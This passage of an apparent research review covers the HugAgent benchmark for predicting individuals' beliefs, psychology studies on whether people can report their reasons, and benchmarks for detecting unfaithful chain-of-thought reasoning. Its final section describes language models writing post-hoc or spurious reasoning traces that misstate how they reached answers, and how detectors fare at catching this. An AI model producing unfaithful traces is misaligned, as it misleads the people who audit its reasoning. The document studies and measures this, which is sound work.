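The margin of tolerance strongly affects the results. When only exact matches count, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score drops from 68.61% to 27.36%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores highest, at 35.65%. But the models' average errors are at least 1.17, compared with 0.68 for people, so the margin alone doesn't explain the gap between models and people.

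All 15 systems predicted stances better than reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 75.09% of stances and 67.40% of reasons, and Qwen2.5-32B on 72.34% and 54.77%. This supports the position paper's claim that getting someone's opinion right is different from getting their reasons right. The margins made reasons easier to match by chance than stances, so they don't explain the difference. A uniformly random guess would match a uniformly random answer 52% of the time on the reason scale and 44% on the stance scale.

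The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between participants. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 92.5% of updates correctly for its best-predicted participant and 28% for its worst. The stronger systems each did worse than random guessing on three to six of the 54 participants.

An earlier version of the benchmark also had 500 synthetic participants, whose beliefs changed by fixed rules. Li and colleagues analyzed 50 of them. If noisy self-reports were the main reason that models fail on updates, the synthetic participants should have been easier to predict, but none of the 13 systems tested on both groups did better on them. This is only weak evidence that noise is not the main cause, because the invented rules may have been harder to guess than real people's reactions.

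The newest models in the comparison are from 2025, and all of them are now well behind the best current models. Newer models were not consistently better at predicting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest update accuracy, but GPT-5-mini did worse on updates than the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 did worse on inference than the small Qwen2.5-7B.

### The combined score

Li and colleagues combine the results into an average-to-individual (ATI) score. Let I be inference accuracy, A update accuracy, and D directional accuracy, which measures whether a model predicts that a rating will go up, go down or stay the same. E converts the average error (MAE) into a score between 0 and 1:

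E = 1 − MAE / MAE_max

where MAE_max is the largest error allowed. The unscaled score is

R = ½I + ½[½(½E + ½A) + ½D]

and the final score places it between random guessing and the human retest:

ATI = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_human − R_random)

With a maximum error of 4, GPT-4o's R is about 0.743, the human R is 0.857 and the random R is 0.496. These values give an ATI of about 68, close to the published 67.29.

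R expands to I/2 + D/4 + A/8 + E/8. Half of the score depends on inference, the task where some of the labels come from a language model, and only an eighth depends on update accuracy. This weighting is why Llama 3.3 70B leads with 69.84 while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more accurate on updates, gets 67.39. The order is not very meaningful, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first if the zoning questions are left out, and the uncertainty in both scores is much larger than the difference between them.

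Directional accuracy also needs careful reading. It is a weighted average of two results:

D = 0.3 × (accuracy on whether the rating changed) + 0.7 × (accuracy on which way it moved)

The second result covers only the cases where the participant's rating and the model's prediction both changed. On healthcare, GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.36% on whether a rating changed, no better than a coin flip, compared with 80% for people. Its accuracy on the direction of change was 88.89% in the cases that counted, which brought its combined directional accuracy to 77.03%. Li and colleagues conclude that models are "change-averse", meaning that they too often predict that a person's ratings will stay the same.

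### What happens without the right interview

A model could do well on HugAgent without learning anything about the individual, for example by guessing what someone of that age and income usually thinks. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the information they gave GPT-4o.

| Information given to GPT-4o | Inference accuracy | Update accuracy | Average update error | ATI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
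| The person's own answers on the topic | 74.66% | 63.11% | 1.29 | 67.29 |
| Background details only | 58.49% | 39.83% | 1.70 | 26.98 |
| Another person's interview on the topic | 54.44% | 39.30% | 1.93 | 10.29 |
| The same person's interview on another topic | 58.56% | 44.64% | 1.62 | 9.64 |

With only background details, GPT-4o did slightly worse on updates than random guessing. It evidently could not reconstruct a typical American's ratings from age, income and housing. Adding the person's own answers raised its score by 23 points. This comparison does not isolate the value of the interview, because the full version also included questionnaire answers.

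Giving GPT-4o another person's interview was no better than giving it none, and it raised the average error from 1.70 to 1.93. This is good evidence that GPT-4o used the interview's content, since an interview it ignored would not have raised the error. Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern on updates, scoring 58.96% with the right person's interview and 38.16% with the wrong person's.

The last row, which matters most for Li and colleagues' interpretation, shows that GPT-4o lost about 18 points on updates when it had to predict someone's views on one topic from their interview on another. They conclude in the 2026 version of the paper that models rely on "associative matching within a topic". On this view, a model finds remarks in the interview that resemble the question and answers along the same lines, instead of working out what the person values and applying it to a new case.

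The controls are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Even a perfect reasoner would do badly with someone else's interview, because it would be reasoning about the wrong person. An interview about healthcare may also contain too little information for anyone to predict the person's view of cameras. To rule this out, Li and colleagues would need to know how well human readers make the same prediction. If human readers also lost 18 points, the drop would reflect how weakly people's opinions on different topics are related, rather than a fault in the model.

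Li and colleagues answer part of this objection with a case study of the participant who disliked equity. This person worried about crime when discussing both apartments and cameras, and opposed redistribution in both housing and healthcare. Values like these should help a model predict someone's views on one topic from their views on another. But the same participant wanted less government in housing and healthcare and more in policing. A model that inferred a general distrust of government from the participant's views on housing and healthcare would have been wrong about policing.

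Results for individual participants varied just as much. Li and colleagues examined four people closely. For one of them, GPT-4o's update accuracy was 91.67% with an interview on the topic being tested and 54.58% with an interview on another topic. For a second person, it fell only from 91.71% to 83.90%, and inference accuracy did not fall. Some people's opinions apparently carry over between topics much better than others', which a single average can't show.

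Longer interviews did not solve the problem either. When Qwen2.5-32B was given more than 20 interview exchanges instead of five, its inference accuracy rose from 68.84% to 77.17%, but its update accuracy fell from 61.79% to 58.96%. A test of Qwen-plus on 23 participants' views of surveillance suggests that a few exchanges matter most. Accuracy stayed about the same when Li and colleagues kept the first seven exchanges and replaced the rest with questions about the weather, but it fell sharply when they removed the first seven. This could happen if the model matches similar remarks, or if it reasons from the few remarks that reveal what a person cares about.

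### When people rationalise

Li and colleagues restrict their claims to self-reported beliefs about three policy issues, and they call the two tasks proxies for reasoning. They also point out that the choice of topics affects the scores. People agree more on uncontroversial issues, which would make a model look better at predicting individuals than it is.

A more basic problem is that people may simplify their reasons or make them up afterwards. A participant can rate privacy 4 out of 5, but can't add that it matters only if the police hold the footage. Another might support cameras because of a burglary next door, but talk about national crime rates in the interview because that sounds more considered. If their questionnaire ratings match what they said in the interview, HugAgent will reward a model for predicting crime rates as the reason, even though the real reason was the burglary.

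The position paper discusses rationalisation for a different purpose, which is to answer the possible objection that models which invent reasons after the fact are only doing what people do. Li and colleagues reply that people's justifications, however imperfect, still draw on their memories, values and beliefs about causes, while a model's may have no such structure behind them. They respond similarly to the objection that human beliefs are often contradictory, arguing that people's contradictions usually have a history that a good simulation should reproduce.

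This may be a fair distinction between people and models, but it doesn't show that people's stated reasons are accurate. The person whose neighbor was burgled could sincerely value public safety and still be wrong about why they changed their mind. People's reports of what they believe now are more reliable than their reports of what led them to believe it, and psychologists have tested the second kind directly.

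### Larger studies of simulated people

Two larger projects also try to predict particular individuals. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024) simulates about a thousand participants, and *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Like HugAgent, both compare models with how consistently people answer when asked again. Li and colleagues describe both as mainly scoring static outcomes, such as survey answers and choices, rather than following how a person's reasoning changes.

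Their larger samples give them a statistical advantage over a benchmark with 54 participants. Their labels also need less justification, because if the aim is to predict how someone will answer a survey question, the recorded answer is itself the target. HugAgent's update labels are survey answers too. They become proxies only when a correct prediction of the ratings 8, 4, 1 and 1 is taken as evidence that the model has followed the participant's reasoning.

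## Whether people can report what moved them

A person who supports surveillance cameras can report at least three different things about that view. "I support cameras" describes what they believe now. "This reminds me of the burglary next door", said while they consider a new policy, describes what they are thinking at that moment. "I support cameras because of the burglary" is a claim about cause and effect. HugAgent's labels mix these. A stance of 8 out of 10 is a present belief, but a 4 out of 5 for privacy could mean either that the participant cares about privacy or that privacy moved them to take their stance.

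### Experiments in which the cause was known

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports earlier and new experiments in which researchers controlled what influenced people, then asked them about it. In one, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it mattered when asked.

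In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they left out the word pairs and said, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that these explanations may be partly true, since the word pair was at most one of several causes. When asked directly, about a third of the students accepted that the words had probably affected them, but not always on the answers that had been affected.

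People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

In an older test of insight by Maier, people had to join two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Maier had first shown some of them a useless hint, by twirling a weight on a cord. All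 of those people said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

The study in the review most relevant to HugAgent's update task is Goethals and Reckman's. The researchers recorded high-school students' views on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, a student working for them argued against each group's position. Most of the students who had supported busing became opponents, and on average they recalled having opposed it from the start, even though they knew the researchers could check. HugAgent avoids this error by recording each rating when the participant gives it, rather than asking participants to recall it later.

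Even reports of present feelings can miss a change that shows in behavior. Valins and Ray showed pictures of snakes to people with a fear of snakes, while playing a calm heartbeat that these people believed was their own. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a control group did, but they did not report being less afraid.

### Observers who guessed equally well

These errors were systematic. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering what happened in their minds. Someone asked why they enjoyed a party says they liked the people there, since people generally enjoy parties for that reason. If this is right, an outsider who knows only the circumstances should explain the behaviour as well as the person does.

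Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor, and the researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. The table shows how closely the readers' average reports correlated with the observers' guesses and with the actual effects.

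| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation with observers' guesses | Correlation with actual effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Both the readers and the observers were right about intelligence, where everybody knows that grades count, with the observers at 0.98. Both groups did badly on the other three qualities. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report has to be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

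This is a good test, but the experiment is weaker than its correlations suggest. Each correlation rests on only five details, so the usual 95% interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averaging also hides anything a reader knew about herself that wasn't true of the others, which is where she would have an advantage over an observer. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between participants' and observers' reports is a confounded test. The results for intelligence show why, since readers who observed their own minds accurately would also agree with observers who guessed accurately.

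Nisbett and Wilson mention other limits. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although most of their own predictions about what would influence people also failed. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. And the experiments don't show that people could never report such causes, for instance if someone told them what to watch for and then interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

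### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues tested whether people would explain a choice they had not made. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap in only 13% of these trials. In most of the rest, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

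*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that earlier comparisons of people's explanations for swapped and unswapped faces found no significant difference in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion. So an annotator with only the transcripts would probably struggle to tell invented reasons from ordinary ones.

The 13% figure understates how often people notice the swap. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Participants noticed 27 of 160 swaps (16.9%) at once, close to the original result. But 12 of the 32 noticed at least one swap immediately, and another 12 reported one afterwards when asked about general problems, for a total of 75%. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found a similar difference among 87 adolescents.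 About 10% noticed at once, while 55% to 58% reported the swap later. Some people evidently notice that something is wrong but carry on with the interview.

The experiment shows that people can invent a reason on the spot and offer it as the reason for their choice, but not that they do so when nobody has tampered with the choice. Few people have a firm opinion about two strangers' faces, and *People confabulate with high confidence* links such inventions to decisions with weak internal support. That would make a participant with strong views on healthcare a more reliable source on their own reasons than one who first thought about zoning during the interview. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites studies in which false feedback shifted political attitudes and reversed moral ones, so a serious topic doesn't guarantee an accurate report.

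### Reporting thoughts as they occur

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) accept most of these findings but argue that the experiments asked the wrong questions. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report getting 315 from 7 × 45 and then reaching 765, but not how they know that 3 + 4 is 7, because that answer comes from long-term memory without intermediate steps. Practice can also make people unable to report the steps of other tasks.

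People asked about the causes of their behavior often have to report something that was never in their short-term memory. In one study from Nisbett and Wilson's review, researchers asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average. The true answer depended on a comparison with a group that had received different instructions, which nobody could remember making. So people inferred an answer, often wrongly.

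Ericsson and Simon's model implies several conditions for a good report. The person should speak while the thought is present or immediately afterwards, and describe one particular occasion instead of how they generally think. The question should not suggest an answer. If someone solving a puzzle says unprompted, "I was first trying to get X", that is better evidence that X was a goal than a "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" Questions about imaginary situations cannot draw on a memory of thinking, since the thinking has not happened.

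Reports that meet these conditions have generally been accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were following before placing each card, then put it where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also point out an often overlooked detail of Maier's experiment. The people who failed to mention the hint were those who described the solution as arriving in a single step rather than several.

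The two sides largely agree about what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish between the content of the mind, which people can report, and its processes, which they can't. Their list of content includes what a person is attending to, their plans, their evaluations and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon observe that this list nearly matches what short-term memory makes available. The two sides still disagree about whether a series of intermediate results amounts to a report of the process. A psychology professor who solved Maier's puzzle described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had the images and that they may even have helped, but not that they were how he solved it.

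HugAgent meets these conditions only in part.

| Condition for a good report | HugAgent |
| --- | --- |
| The person reports thoughts as they occur | Partly. Participants explain their views aloud or in writing, but may have formed them years earlier. |
| The question is about a particular occasion | Mostly not. The questions are about opinions in general. |
| The question does not suggest an answer | Partly. The interview starts with open questions, but later ones ask, for example, whether privacy has a positive or negative effect on support. |
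| The situation is real | No. The scenarios in the update task are imaginary policies. |

The last failure matters less for HugAgent's ratings, because a participant's 8 for the two-day limit on footage is a present reaction to the description, and people can report those fairly well. The rating is a poor guide only if someone treats it as a forecast of how the participant would respond to the real policy, or as a record of how they arrived at the number. HugAgent could collect better evidence of how participants arrive at their ratings by having them think aloud while they rate each scenario.

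A separate problem is that people may leave reasons out of their reports. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's view that a transcript is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out. A participant who never mentions property values may still care about them. Ericsson and Simon's model is also hard to refute unless researchers settle in advance what people will attend to. Otherwise, researchers can explain away almost any wrong report by supposing that the person never attended to the cause.

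### Comparing reported weights with choices

A newer method gives people many choices and checks their reports against the pattern. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Afterwards the participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. In the simplest model of such choices, a home's value is

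V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x₁ to x₉ describe the home and w₁ to w₉ are the person's weights. A person using this method picks the home with the higher V. Given enough choices, a computer can estimate the weights that fit them best. Only about 40% of participants seemed to choose this way. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the others, so Morris and colleagues fitted models of those as well. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full formula, which could make an accurate report look wrong.

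For each participant, the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones was calculated. It averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It averaged 0.57 when participants chose between real films and then had to watch a trailer for one they had picked. People who used a single attribute could score a perfect 1 just by naming it, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

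Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each observer all 100 choices made by one participant and paid the observer for inferring that participant's weights accurately. The observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' 0.80 and 0.57. So people knew something about their own choices that paid observers could not infer from watching them. The participants were also more accurate than specialists expected. In a survey of 147 decision scientists, the average prediction for the studies of homes was 0.44, and none predicted more than 0.80.

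These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would accurately report influences that are noticeable and plausible. Morris and colleagues told participants to watch how they made their choices, and every attribute was on the screen and was a sensible reason to prefer a home. Participants didn't have to report a hidden influence, such as whether a home appeared on the left or the right.

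The advantage over observers also doesn't prove that people watched themselves deciding. Someone who has always hated traffic can report a heavy weight on traffic without remembering any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by checking whether observers did better when they resembled the participant in age, income and so on. Similar observers did no better, but a person's tastes are only loosely related to such facts. This may not matter much for a benchmark, which needs an accurate label however the participant arrived at it.

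Accuracy may also depend on what people are choosing. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and reports that they had limited awareness of what drove their choices. With only three choices per attribute, the estimated weights would be much less certain than those of Morris and colleagues, so some of the mismatch could come from errors in the estimates rather than in people's reports.

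HugAgent's lists of 10 to 13 reasons resemble the nine attributes, and ratings of listed, plausible reasons are the kind of self-report that did well here. But HugAgent lacks the 100 choices. If participants also chose between pairs of policies that differed in cost, privacy and effect on crime, researchers could check whose ratings of reasons matched their choices.

### Think-aloud studies with hundreds of people

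Classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants because transcripts took a long time to analyse. Language models have made much larger studies possible. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) works. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the combinations the person had tried, in order. After exclusions, 4,947 attempts by 541 people remained.

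To check the diagrams, two of the researchers coded 50 random transcripts by hand. The models agreed with the researchers somewhat less than the researchers agreed with each other, but the best model's diagrams usually captured the main path to the solution. The researchers needed over eight hours for the 50 transcripts, while the model they chose coded the whole set in under two hours for $74.

A comparison with 60 people who played silently tested whether talking had changed how the speakers played. On the same problems, the silent group solved 53% and the speakers 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. The speakers took about seven seconds longer, but both groups found much the same problems hard. This suggests that talking slowed people down without changing their approach, which is consistent with an earlier analysis of 94 studies.

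Neither check compares the speaker's words with their thoughts. Two coders can agree perfectly on what a transcript contains even if the speaker left out half of what they were thinking. This is a practical concern, because 1,240 of the original 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the game, even though a program prompted people who fell silent. Wurgaft and colleagues found subgoals, such as making 12 first, in only 9% of attempts. By Duncker's rule, that is a minimum, since some players may have set subgoals without saying so.

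The game allows another kind of partial check that an interview about zoning does not, which is to compare what people say with the solution they enter. If someone says "six times four" and then enters a solution containing 6 × 4, their report fits their behaviour.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compare 1,346 human think-aloud traces on 30 problems with about 192,000 traces from 18 models. They look for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or going back to an earlier one, and relate them to whether the final answer was right. When people got a problem wrong, their traces became incoherent and contained more remarks about their own uncertainty or limits, whereas models' traces stayed highly coherent when their answers were wrong.

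Success on the problem is a useful outside standard. That the human traces predict it shows they contain information about how the reasoning went, which would be unlikely if people were making up a tidy story. But a trace can predict failure without being an accurate list of steps, just as a hesitant voice can. The comparison also treats speech and a model's written trace as the same kind of record, though a person thinking aloud is trying to report thoughts, while a model may have learned to write whatever leads to a good answer.

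### Predicting a choice, giving a reason and explaining it

If people's own reasons are uncertain, a model deserves limited credit for reproducing them. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three achievements that researchers tend to conflate. Predicting a decision requires only getting new choices right. Generating a rationale requires an account that readers or experts find plausible. Explaining a decision requires evidence that the account identifies what produced or shaped the decision.

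A system can predict people's choices and give believable reasons for them without identifying what moved them. One program could predict choices from correlations, and another could read each prediction and write a believable reason for it. Together they would pass most current tests, even though the reasons had nothing to do with the person. Wang accepts that a reasoning trace that improves predictions is better evidence than a plausible story, but a trace can help a model predict without describing what went on in the person.

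Wang proposes four requirements before anyone credits a model with an explanation:

1. Name the target, such as a person's sensitivity to losses or a rule they follow.
2. Show that the evidence would come out differently for a system that merely predicts and narrates.
3. Use a test suited to the target. Eye movements can test a claim about attention, for instance, and changed circumstances can test a claim about causes.
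4. Limit the conclusion to the task, population and level of detail tested.

Gambling, which Wang also uses as an example, shows what this involves. Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will refuse a coin flip that pays $110 or costs $100, and explains that losses hurt more than gains please. A general dislike of risk would also cause the refusal. Researchers could then offer a choice between a sure $100 and a coin flip that pays $210 or nothing. Taking the flip would still leave the person $110 better off or $100 worse off than declining it, but they could no longer lose money. People should be more willing to take this second flip if they refused the first because of losses, and about as reluctant if they generally dislike risk.

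The standard still tests prediction, so a good enough predictor could pass it. But it requires predictions in cases where rival explanations disagree, which ordinary test sets may not contain. Wang deliberately sets no numerical threshold, so two reviewers could still disagree about whether a study had met the standard.

Another objection is that it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard than people, whose explanations are often wrong too. Wang replies that psychologists already treat what people say about themselves as data that needs checking, and that the same caution should apply to models. For HugAgent, correctly predicting a 4 for privacy would not show that privacy moved people. Researchers would have to change how much a camera policy threatens privacy, keep the rest of the policy the same, and see whether support changes.

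## Annotators' judgement and computations fixed by design as labels for a model's reasoning

A model's reasoning trace is also a kind of self-report, and like a person's, it may omit or misstate what led to the answer. A benchmark that tests whether traces are faithful therefore needs labels that record what the model computed. Some researchers have had experts read and judge traces. Others have designed tasks or altered models so that they know something about the computation in advance.

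### Experts who read the traces

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 378 questions came from existing benchmarks of logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biology (part of Humanity's Last Exam).

The experts had to judge whether each trace matched the model's internal reasoning, not whether the answer was right. A trace with a false premise or an arithmetic error could count as faithful if the model had reasoned that way. The instruction sheet listed three labels: 0 for unfaithful, 1 for faithful and 2 for cases the expert could not settle. The experts also wrote a short reason for each label.

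About 42% of the unfaithful traces showed what Shen and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes steps to justify it. A typical sign is that the trace argues at length for one option and barely mentions the others. Most of the rest were "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps don't properly connect the question to the answer, often because the model skips one.

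Each expert first labelled every trace alone. They then discussed the cases on which they disagreed or had little confidence, checked each other's labels, and discarded any case they still could not agree on. Their final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But kappa was calculated after the experts had persuaded each other and dropped the hardest cases, so it doesn't measure how often two experts working alone would choose the same label.

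| | Faithful traces | Unfaithful traces | Share unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

By these labels, nearly a quarter of correct answers had an unfaithful trace, and nearly half of wrong answers had a faithful one. Shen and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B on algebra (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful traces (26% against 22%). With only about 100 questions per model, the difference in faithfulness could easily be due to chance.

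### What a reader can know about the computation

The experts could see only the text, so Shen and colleagues treat visible signs of unfaithfulness as a practical substitute for the model's internal reasoning.

A question from *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) shows the difficulty: is the product of the two smallest prime numbers greater than their sum? A model that answers "yes" to every question about prime numbers could still write a trace that multiplies 2 by 3, adds 2 and 3, and compares 6 with 5. That trace would look like an honest account of how the model reached its answer.

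A mistake in a trace can be good evidence that the trace is unfaithful. In one version of the example, the trace gives the sum as 23 but then compares 6 with 5, so the model evidently did not use the sum it had written down. The absence of such mistakes, however, is only weak evidence that a trace is faithful.

Even the signs of unfaithfulness are ambiguous. A trace that skips a step may be incomplete rather than false. If a model did jump to a conclusion, a trace with the same jump accurately describes its bad reasoning, yet the instruction sheet lists logical jumps as a reason to label a trace unfaithful. This may partly explain why the share of unfaithful traces on logic questions rose from 18% for easy problems to 38% for hard ones.

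In one published example, a model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it had not stood for anything, and chose the correct option. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful, saying that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion fits the earlier steps, since a word that English borrowed from Greek is not an acronym. In another example, the experts' reason was that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". They were guessing that the model chose its answer before it wrote the steps, which cannot be determined from the text.

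Shen and colleagues tested 11 automatic methods for detecting unfaithful traces, and language models acting as judges usually agreed best with the experts. A judge that assessed whole traces had F1 scores between 42 and 79 out of 100. However, its prompt described faithfulness and the signs of unfaithfulness much as the experts' instructions did. Its agreement with the experts is therefore evidence that readers with similar instructions notice similar things, which makes the labels reliable but doesn't show that they are valid.

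The judge did worse on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible explanations. But random guessing also had a lower F1 on these two models, at 10 to 38 compared with 35 to 47 for the smaller ones. Part of the drop is probably due to the two models producing fewer unfaithful traces, which tends to lower F1.

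### A mix-up in the label codes

Each trace in the public dataset has a faithful-or-unfaithful label and a code from 1 to 4 that combines faithfulness with whether the answer was right. In July 2026, a reanalysis by Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the dataset's documentation reversed right and wrong answers in its description of the codes.

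| Code | Meaning in the data | Traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wrong answer, faithful trace | 281 |
| 2 | Wrong answer, unfaithful trace | 233 |
| 3 | Correct answer, faithful trace | 682 |
| 4 | Correct answer, unfaithful trace | 107 |

They established this by comparing the models' stored answers with the answer key. Of the 682 traces with code 3, for example, 679 had the correct answer. Someone independently reported the mismatch on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July. The labels had not changed, so the mistake does not undermine the benchmark's published results, but it would have misled anyone who used the documentation to pick out traces with wrong answers, because the traces they picked would have had correct ones.

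Readers could similarly misread the labels in the original paper, because its instruction sheet uses 1 for faithful, while its formal definition and published examples use 1 for unfaithful.

More importantly, the labels changed between the paper and the 2026 release. The number of correct answers with unfaithful traces fell from 185 to 107, while the number of wrong answers with faithful traces rose from 189 to 281. The share of unfaithful traces that came with wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%. The two sets contain different numbers of traces, and the older labels are no longer public, so nobody outside the project can tell how many traces changed label. The shift still casts doubt on the high agreement reported for the first version.

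### Detection on right and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether detectors of unfaithfulness detect something else instead. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfaithful trace higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

A "detector" that uses only whether the answer is wrong scored 0.70, higher than any of the automatic metrics tested, though its lead over the best of them could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini, judging without seeing the correct answer, scored 0.78. The table shows the results for right and wrong answers separately.

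| Detector | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Number of steps that earlier text does not support | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

None of the automatic metrics was detectably better than chance at identifying unfaithful reasoning when the answer was wrong, and the judge did much worse on wrong answers than on correct ones. This matters in practice because people who audit a model are likely to look hardest at its wrong answers and will want to know which came with faithful reasoning. The metrics were tested on 633 traces from two small models, so the test could have missed a modest ability to detect unfaithfulness on wrong answers.

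The step-removal score is far enough below 0.5 on correct answers to need an explanation. For a trace with T steps and a final answer a, the score is

S = (1/T) × Σᵢ |P(a | whole trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

where P is the model's probability of giving that answer. A high S means that the answer depends on the written steps, which is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. But among correct answers, the traces that the experts considered faithful averaged 0.23, and those they considered unfaithful averaged 0.41.

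Angdembay and colleagues suggest that removing a step changes little when a model can really solve the problem, because it can work out the missing step itself. When the justification is made up, the model may be unable to reach the answer without that step. On this account, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text.

The disagreement between the experts and the metric may come from two different ideas of faithfulness, so it does not show that the experts were right and the metric wrong. If a model can reach an answer without its written steps, those steps may be sound but play little part in producing it. An expert would call the trace faithful because the reasoning is good, while the metric would give it a low score because the model did not need the steps.

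Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations. On wrong answers, a probe separated Llama's faithful and unfaithful traces with an AUROC of 0.67, but they found no reliable effect for Qwen. They obtained the activations by feeding each finished trace back into the model, so the probe may have picked up features of the text. The Llama result therefore doesn't confirm that the experts had detected something about the model's computation. A separate text classifier found nothing useful on wrong answers, but a stronger one might.

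### Building the answer into the task

To establish truth by construction, researchers design a task or alter a model so that only one process could have produced the output. A reader then doesn't have to guess which process the model used.

Suppose one made-up table randomly assigns 1,000 people to numbered lockers, and another randomly assigns a different object to each locker. Anna has locker 4,817, which contains a green scarf. If a model asked what is in Anna's locker answers "a green scarf", it has almost certainly combined the two entries, since a guess would be right only once in 1,000 times. A trace that takes the answer from another locker must be wrong about the process. Mistakes are informative too. If the model names the object in locker 4,871, it probably swapped two digits, and a trace that cites 4,817 does not report the lookup that produced the answer.

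The output shows that the model used information from both entries in its answer, but not that it looked them up in the order it wrote or relied on the written steps at all.

In 2026, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva introduced BonaFide, a benchmark with constructed labels. They found, according to Angdembay and colleagues, that several metrics that work by disturbing a trace scored below chance against those labels. This makes it less likely that the poor results on FaithCoT-Bench come only from its experts' mistakes.

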